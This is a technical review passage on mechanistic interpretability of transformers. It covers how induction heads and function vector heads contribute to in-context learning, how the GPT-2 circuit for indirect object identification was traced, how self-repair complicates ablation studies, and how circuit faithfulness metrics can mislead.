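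The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers switched off a head and measured the token-loss difference $D$ again. In small attention-only models, almost all of $D$ depended on induction heads, while removing most other heads raised it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, the earlier text contributes more to the prediction, so $D$ rises even though the model has become worse.

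They had no ablations for their full-scale models. The cost of a full set grows with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{4/3}$, so a model a thousand times larger costs ten thousand times as much to test. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
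| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes a few individual heads in large models. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching next word when a passage reappeared in another language. Another helped with a made-up classification task in which each line followed one of four word patterns. At "January bird", it attended mostly to the earlier line "April fish", which has the same pattern (a month and an animal), rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions. These heads suggest that induction can work on meanings as well as exact tokens, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

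Olsson and colleagues thought the most convincing rival explanation was that large models have room for many other combinations of heads, which could together matter more than induction heads if they also form during the abrupt change.

Even in small models, causal evidence that a head contributes to a task doesn't show that it is the main contributor. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes removing the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and scoring how well they completed copied text. Removing the entire MLP in the same layer lowered the score by as much or more. In Pythia 70M, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an MLP is much larger than a head and does many other things. Still, the result means that the head's effect can't be used to measure how much of the task attention performs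 alone.

### Function vector heads

A function vector (FV) head is an attention head whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared such heads with induction heads in 12 models of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found FV heads with a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced:

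1. Run many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and average each head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might come with "late". The examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and see how much this raises the model's output for the correct answer.

For head $a$, task $t$ and shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$, the FV score is

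$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. The average comes from prompts with many different words, so a head that scores well must be supplying information about the task itself. As a further check, the researchers added up the average outputs of the strongest FV heads and inserted the sum about a third of the way through the model. In most of the models, this restored most of the accuracy that shuffling had destroyed.

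Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads are mostly different. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, and in seven of the 12 models the two sets did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had a similarly high FV score. Removing induction heads may therefore remove some of the task information too.

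To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads, the researchers removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting with those that scored highest as one type, but kept any head in the top 2% for the other type. They replaced each removed head's output with its average, which disturbs a model less than setting it to zero. They then tested few-shot accuracy, with ten examples per prompt, on 19 tasks not used to find the FV heads.

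Removing induction heads without this precaution hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. With the precaution, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still hurt accuracy seriously, and the gap between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

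The precaution also narrows the conclusion because it spares the heads that rank high on both scores, and some of the abstract induction heads in the 2022 study might be among them. Yin and Steinhardt have good evidence that heads that only copy contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but weaker evidence against the possibility that heads that copy literal sequences also do more abstract work.

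The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered it more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank with size. The 2022 and 2025 findings can therefore both be right for what each study measured, but they don't fit together perfectly. The strongest evidence from 2022 comes from small models, yet in models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head didn't affect the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. The 2022 ablations didn't exclude FV heads, and many of the models had no MLPs, but neither study tests whether this explains the mismatch.

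Induction heads may also affect how FV heads form. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens, and FV heads emerged around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before FV heads did, so FV heads can't explain the early improvement.

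Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why the induction scores of some function vector (FV) heads fall during training. Learning induction may help these heads learn a better mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that FV heads with little induction activity are important on their own. The first doesn't explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form.

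### Early and late tokens

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three newer models in the 3-billion-parameter class. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second grew to that depth during training, starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating blocks of four, which then trained separately. The third was a looped model, which runs one block of eight layers twice on every pass. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

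The main pattern from 2025 held in all three models. FV heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of the heads and plotted the increase in loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Removing FV heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads raised the loss less at first and more as the text went on. In the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary transformer, induction heads became more important than FV heads for predicting late tokens.

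In the ordinary transformer, FV heads matter more than induction heads even for late tokens, but induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference, $D$, because $D$ measures only how much the loss differs between early and late positions. The numbers in the following example are invented, but the curves have this shape. Suppose that removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both position 50 and position 500. $D$ doesn't change. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 nats at position 50 and by 0.3 at position 500, $D$ falls by 0.2, although the model predicts better at both positions than it does without FV heads. A large effect on $D$ therefore shows that a head's contribution grows with context, not that the head contributes more than others to predicting late tokens.

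The ordinary and grown models have the same final depth and take the same compute to run, but they rely on induction heads to different degrees. Training history probably explains much of the difference. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads of the grown model back through the duplications and found that ten descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much a transformer depends on induction heads may therefore vary even among models of the same size trained on the same data.

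### When the answer is already in the text

Few-shot tasks often require a word that isn't in the examples. Induction heads should do better when the right token has already appeared and the hard part is choosing between several candidates. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sequences that are ambiguous at the level of single tokens.

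Suppose a sequence repeats the three chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" many times in random order. The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third. A head that attends equally to every earlier token that followed "c" can't distinguish these cases. The experiments used eight random tokens in four different orders, with each order repeated eight times. They also included a harder version in which the chunks formed larger repeating units.

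Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict both kinds of sequence from context alone. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of every induction head to zero, the accuracy of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

This effect is much larger than the one Yin and Steinhardt found, and the most likely reason is the difference in task. Every correct answer here is a token that has followed the current one before, so the task requires almost exactly what induction heads do. The methods also differ, since Saanum and colleagues removed all induction heads at once, including any that might also be FV heads.

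The heads that solved the task were more selective than the textbook induction head. Induction heads in earlier layers attended equally to all previous successors of the current token, while some in later layers learned, over the course of the sequence, to attend to successors from the right chunk. These later heads seem to use information from what the researchers call context-matching heads, whose outputs indicate whether the current chunk is the same as the previous one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one context-matching head has the attention pattern of a previous-token head. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it no longer favoured those from the right chunk.

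A previous-token head can carry more than the identity of the previous token, because by the middle of the network the vector it reads already contains information from further back. Each such read moves that information forward one more position. Here, removing the head impaired the choice between candidates much more than the ability to find them. Under the simplest account of induction, removing it should have destroyed both abilities.

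The evidence from ordinary language is more limited. Saanum and colleagues wrote 16 prompts with a similar ambiguity, such as one that mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and then ends on "San" where only Antonio makes sense. The more flexible induction heads attended more to the right continuation. The test recorded only where the heads attended, so it doesn't show that the models' answers depended on them. The researchers also doubt that their circuit is powerful enough for puzzles that require inferring an abstract rule from a few examples.

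### Having the signature and carrying the load

All these studies identify induction heads by a signature, usually the attention pattern on repeated random tokens. A head can show this pattern without the model depending on that head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) call a mechanism load-bearing if removing it harms the behaviour in question. They tried to produce the signature deliberately to test whether the mechanism would also become load-bearing.

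They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or mixed with short snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice in a row. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural passages, a share that fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some natural text. Other versions used reversed copies, or a mixture of both directions.

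On standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. On 19 few-shot tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. The researchers then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer and compared the change in accuracy on these tasks with the effect of removing the same number of random heads:

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | With repeated snippets, induction heads removed | With repeated snippets, random heads removed |
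|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the model trained on natural text depended more on its top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the snippets produces many induction heads early on, which can then substitute for one another, while training on natural text leaves the model reliant on a few.

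The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the smallest model, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17%, nearly as large as the effect of interest. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads than the one trained on repeated snippets, so its greater dependence on them is to be expected. Only the two smaller sizes show a contrast between how early and strongly induction heads form and how much the model depends on them. The losses in the table also don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz didn't exclude heads with high FV scores from removal.

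Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found signature and load coming apart within single models as they trained. The study follows Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. At up to ten points in training, Xu listed every head that attended to the induction target at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. If $A$ is the set of heads that first passed this test and $B$ the final set, their overlap is

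$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap between the earlier and final sets of heads was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Two sets of four heads that share two members have an overlap of 0.33, so these values don't necessarily mean that almost all the heads were replaced. The sets are also small, with only three or four heads at the end of training, so adding or removing one head changes the overlap a lot. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the overlap was 0.33 because the circuit grew from one head to three.

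In the other two models, strong heads did lose the signature. OLMoE's two leading induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 times and 1 time. Xu removed such heads from the finished models, and the effect depended on what they had become. Some now put most of their attention on the first token of the text, and removing them changed nothing. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier copy. Removing one of OLMoE's former leaders, now a head of this kind, lowered accuracy on the synthetic induction test by 3.1 percentage points. Removing another duplicate-token head, which had never shown the induction signature, lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

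The signature is therefore an unreliable guide to which heads a model depends on, since it can pick out heads the model doesn't depend on and miss ones it does. Xu counts finding the earlier copy as a step of induction. The standard two-head mechanism has no separate step for this, so OLMoE may be using another route as well.

These results are very uncertain. The finished models got only 4–5% of the synthetic test right before any ablation, each model comes from a single training run, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. Another run might well distribute the roles differently. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of simplified transformers, found that when several circuits could solve the same task, the random starting weights determined which one formed.

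The design of the cache might influence where induction heads form. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention to save memory. Each layer stores one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values of all its heads from it. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this type with 114 million parameters. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, whereas ordinary transformers usually have them in several layers. They suspect that sharing a compressed vector makes it efficient for these heads to be in the same layer.

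If that were general, it would matter for whether a transformer can use the tokens it stores, because a model whose induction heads all read from one layer would depend heavily on that layer's cache entries. But the finding comes from one training run of one small model, with no ordinary transformer trained on the same data for comparison. The five heads also had weak scores, between 0.19 and 0.25 on a scale where the best previous-token heads reached 0.97, and S and colleagues measured them on children's stories instead of repeated random tokens. They didn't remove the heads to see whether the model needed them, and they present the finding as a hypothesis.

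### What carries over to large models

The ablations that separate induction heads from FV heads have only been run on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt mention an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, in which removing induction heads from a 66-billion-parameter model reduced few-shot accuracy. That study didn't control for the overlap between the two kinds of head. The largest current models are far bigger, and many don't use standard attention throughout.

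Among the models tested so far, larger ones rely less on pure induction heads for few-shot tasks. If the trend continues, these heads are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning in the largest models, and the 2022 conjecture is wrong about what most people mean by in-context learning. That is the more likely outcome, but predicting it means extrapolating from small models to large ones, as the conjecture did.

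Large models may still depend on induction heads. These heads contribute more to prediction as a text gets longer, and the tested models depended heavily on them when the answer had to come from an earlier repetition. A long report that repeats the same names, or a program that reuses its variables, is more like those repetition tests than like a list of antonyms.

Routes between positions remain just as important if FV heads get more of the credit, because information about the task still has to travel by attention from the examples to the place where the model answers. But each token matters less. If an induction head can't attend to "tin" in the story about Mira's passport, no other token supplies the word. An FV head conveys what the examples have in common, so the model might lose its path to one of ten antonym pairs and still infer the task from the other nine. Few-shot accuracy is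 therefore a poor test of whether a model can use each token it stores, since the answer can be correct even when a token is unreachable.

None of these experiments required a model to draw one inference and then use it for another. Kapl and colleagues gave their models mathematical word problems, which the grown and looped versions solved more often than the ordinary one, but they ablated heads on simpler tasks. The 2022 study gives only weak support to the claim by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that reasoning depends on routes across layers, since a model can do very well on the token-loss difference by completing repeated names such as "The Dursleys".

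## How a circuit is identified and what its redundancy means

Removing a class of heads shows how much a model depends on them, but not what they pass to one another. To find out whether a model carries information along a particular route, researchers have to trace it from head to head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) did this for a simple English sentence in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

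The prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple induction head would wrongly predict "the", because the prompt ends in "to" and "the" followed the earlier "to".

### What counts as a circuit

A model can be represented as a graph $M$ whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge connects two components if the output of one can feed into the other. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph of $M$ that accounts for a specified behaviour. Wang and colleagues count a head at each token position as a separate node, because the same head may matter at the token "John" but do nothing useful at "store".

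Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" before the model converts scores into probabilities. Its average over many such prompts, $F(M)$, was 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

Ranking Mary above John is easier than answering correctly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, gives its accuracy as 79.7%, presumably because the right name must then rank above every other word. A circuit for the logit difference explains how the model ranks one name above the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

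### What each test can show

The simplest evidence is an attention pattern. If a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", it is reading mainly from that token. The pattern doesn't show what the head copies, whether later layers use it, or why the head read from "Mary" and not "John".

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a component by replacing that component's output, and the result varies with the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, which can disturb the model for irrelevant reasons because later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation uses the average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. This average still indicates that a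 name belongs in a given position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Patching from a run with unrelated names into the normal run, also called resample ablation, tests whether the answer depends on the activation. Researchers can also patch from the normal run into the run with unrelated names to test whether the activation is enough to restore the right answer.

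All these interventions change everything downstream of the component. Path patching tests a single connection, from a head $h$ to a receiver $r$, which can be a later head's query, key or value, or the final output. Wang and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and record all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give $h$ its output from the altered prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Record what $r$ would now receive.
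3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the input to $r$ with the recorded one, and let all later components respond.

In step 2, the change can reach $r$ only directly or through MLPs, because it cannot alter any other head's output. If the logit difference falls in step 3, the model depends on the connection. Choosing the query, key or value as the receiver also shows whether the two heads are linked by Q-, K- or V-composition.

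Attention knockout stops one position from reading another without changing the model's components. Researchers set the score $s_{ti}$ to minus infinity before the softmax in the chosen heads and layers, so position $t$ takes nothing from position $i$. If the model fails when "to" can't read from "Mary" in any layer, the missing information must travel directly between those two positions. If the model still answers correctly, the name may have gone through a position in between, such as the comma. The knockout also increases the other attention weights, since they must sum to one. If "Mary" had a weight of 0.6, all the other weights grow by a factor of 2.5. Deleting a token's keys and values from one head's cache has the same effect as blocking every later position from reading that token in that head.

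### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the scores of the two names, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Class | Heads | Position they write to | Position they read from | What they pass on |
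|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Location of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads (V-composition) |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Identity of "John", to the induction heads (K-composition) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Location of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads (V-composition) |
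| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Which name and location to avoid, to the name movers (Q-composition) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary", to the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Usually little, until the name movers are gone |

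The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns than the rest of their class and act mainly on the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

A name mover head carries the content of "Mary" to the end of the sentence in one read. In a test on many names, the name movers' OV circuits ranked the name they read in their top five predictions more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head. They would copy "John" just as reliably, so the rest of the circuit has to direct their attention to "Mary".

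The longest chain that does this takes three reads. A previous-token head copies the identity of the first "John" into the position of "went". At the second "John", an induction head finds that copy and reads from "went". An S-inhibition head then reads from the second "John" and brings the result to the final "to", where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The duplicate-token heads provide a shorter path because, at the second "John", they read directly from the first.

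Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the S-inhibition heads pass on, so they patched in their outputs from prompts with different names, different name positions, or both. Two signals explained most of the results:

$$F \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n.$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the signal about the location of the first "John" is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary". The number $n$ is 1 if the signal about the name is correct, 0 if it is an unrelated name, and −1 if it is "Mary". With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, which favored "John" almost as strongly as the original difference had favored "Mary".

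The location matters more than twice as much as the name, so these heads mostly pass on a pointer. The pointer seems to be relative, since adding text at the start of the prompt made no difference. It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, but Wang and colleagues didn't work out how an induction head writes a location. In the textbook account, an induction head that reads from "went" raises the score of "went" as the next word.

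Because the circuit relies on the wrong name being the repeated one, repeating the right name should make the model fail. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

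### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored a circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and measuring the resulting logit difference, which they called $F(C)$. They proposed three criteria for judging a circuit.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, meaning that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46 and achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

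Faithfulness can't reveal a missing spare. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task and needs only one of them to work. Either circuit is faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is wrong about what happens when that one fails. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to react alike to damage. For every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

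should be small. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every node $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a real difference, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The circuit did well on minimality in that every node contributed at least 1% of the model's logit difference, though some contributed little more. Completeness was harder to establish. There are too many subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a search for the worst case. The gaps were small for random subsets and whole classes, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something, but the researchers couldn't identify it because the worst subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways they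 couldn't interpret.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three heads with less distinct patterns. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did. But random damage showed that it was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the wrong circuit.

The 26 heads also can't do the task by themselves. Wang and colleagues left all MLPs in place when they tested the circuit, and when they separately knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit describes how information moves between positions but doesn't explain much of what happens to it at each position.

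### When other heads take over

Before they had found the backup heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the heads that deliver the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, so this ablation alone would make the name movers seem almost irrelevant.

Other heads had changed their behaviour. Of the eight that the researchers labelled backup name movers, four closely resembled ordinary name movers, and the others attended to the names in different ways. The negative name movers also lowered the score of "Mary" less than before, and one of them began to raise it. So the model recovered partly because other heads did the same job and partly because the negative name movers suppressed the answer less.

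McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured a component's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the answer, with everything else unchanged. Its total effect is how much the score falls when the researchers ablate the component and let the outputs of later components change in response. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break whatever relied on the component.

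McGrath and colleagues removed one layer's attention output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the leading answer's lost score. When an early layer's attention was removed, later attention layers did much of the compensating. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score and lowered it less after the removal.

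Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate for removed components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model also compensates but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on general text in several model families when they removed single heads, a less drastic change than removing a whole layer's attention. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was substantial on average for many heads in later layers, but it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and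 did better without the head.

Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by less and the remaining components count for more. Suppose the other components contribute 10 to the answer's score and the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%, the 10 becomes about 10.2, which recovers 0.2 of the missing 0.5 even though no other component's output has changed. The scores of wrong answers grow as well. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

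Another part comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head. A few neurons often accounted for most of the anti-erasure, but which neurons varied with the prompt.

Subtraction of this kind seems to be common in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's update tended to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates are equal in length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's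 output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

This fits anti-erasure well, because a layer that corrects a fixed share of what it receives will correct less when it receives less. It can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, since GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern. It also means some of what a head writes survives for only one layer, so a later head that depends on it may receive a weaker version.

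A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a route is unused. A large effect is better evidence that the model depends on a component, but it can also mislead, because ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real text would cause. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason, and suggest holding the normalisation fixed or patching single paths. They also note that compensation is usually incomplete. Researchers who only want to know whether a head belongs in a circuit can often still tell, unless the case is borderline.

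Some steps have better substitutes than others. With only the circuit running, removing all four S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from about 3 to 0.24. Removing the three duplicate-token heads lowered it to 0.60, and removing the four induction heads lowered it to 0.97, so neither of the two paths that locate the first "John" can replace the other. Removing entire classes of heads from the whole model had similar effects, which suggests that no other part of the model can do these steps well. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

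A stored token can remain usable after the model loses one route to it. If the name movers fail, several backup heads can read "Mary" from the same position. If the S-inhibition heads fail, the name movers can still read "Mary", but they also read "John", so the answer is close to a guess even though the content of "Mary" arrives. Redundancy in this circuit protects the final read much better than the reads that direct it.

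### More than one circuit can pass the test

Redundancy means that a model has several working mechanisms. A separate problem is that several descriptions of the same mechanism can fit the evidence equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as logic gates in more than 500 ways.

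The 85 circuits share only six hidden neurons, so they must overlap heavily and are not independent backups. With so many candidates, a perfect faithfulness score does little to establish which circuit explains the network's behaviour. Larger networks had many more possible explanations, and no network of any size had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four tasks made no significant difference. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that recognised handwritten digits.

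None of these networks was a transformer, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be milder in language models trained on varied data. But the 13-head and 26-head circuits for indirect object identification both came close to the full model's performance, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear. Damage tests could distinguish the two circuits, which is a reason to require more than faithfulness.

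The score also depends on how researchers compute it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the circuit for indirect object identification. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of nodes at specific positions. When they ablated edges instead, which matches the claim about the circuit more closely, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position instead of only specific ones.

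A circuit's score even depends on whether the results are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to more than 500%. Miller and colleagues saw the same kind of distortion in real data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied a lot among ordinary prompts, so a circuit that matches the model well on average may describe it badly on many individual prompts.

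Some of these disagreements have no right answer, because the choice of ablation helps define what is being asked. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights they knew exactly, since a program had generated them. The model reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information, and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

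A claim that a model needs some route is therefore incomplete until it specifies the behaviour, what replaced the removed signal, and whether other components could respond. Researchers still have no agreed standard for evaluating such claims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for one and propose a common framework in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

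### Explaining why a head reads where it does

Circuit research has since moved towards smaller units than heads. An attribution graph explains a model's answer to a single prompt in terms of features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output scores, and error terms for what the features don't capture. Its edges show how much each node adds to another. To make these contributions add up exactly, the method replaces the MLPs with simpler components and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt.

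An attribution graph built with frozen attention can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. For the sentence about Mary and John, it could show that "Mary" at the start contributed to "Mary" at the end, but not why the name movers read from "Mary" and not "John". The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, and the graph takes the resulting attention pattern as given. It would therefore miss most of what Wang and colleagues discovered.

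Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed QK attributions at Anthropic to fill this gap. The idea follows from the form of the attention score. Suppose the vector at the reading position is a sum of features $f$ with strengths $a_f$, and the vector at the source is a sum of features $g$ with strengths $b_g$. Leaving aside scaling and the treatment of position, the score is then

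$$s_{ti} = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_i = \sum_{f,\,g} a_f\, b_g\; f^\top W_{QK}\, g.$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the example, we would expect a strongly negative term for the pair made up of a feature at "to" for avoiding the repeated name and a feature that marks the first "John". Kamath and colleagues add this information to attribution graphs, so a graph can show both what a head moved and why it read from that position.

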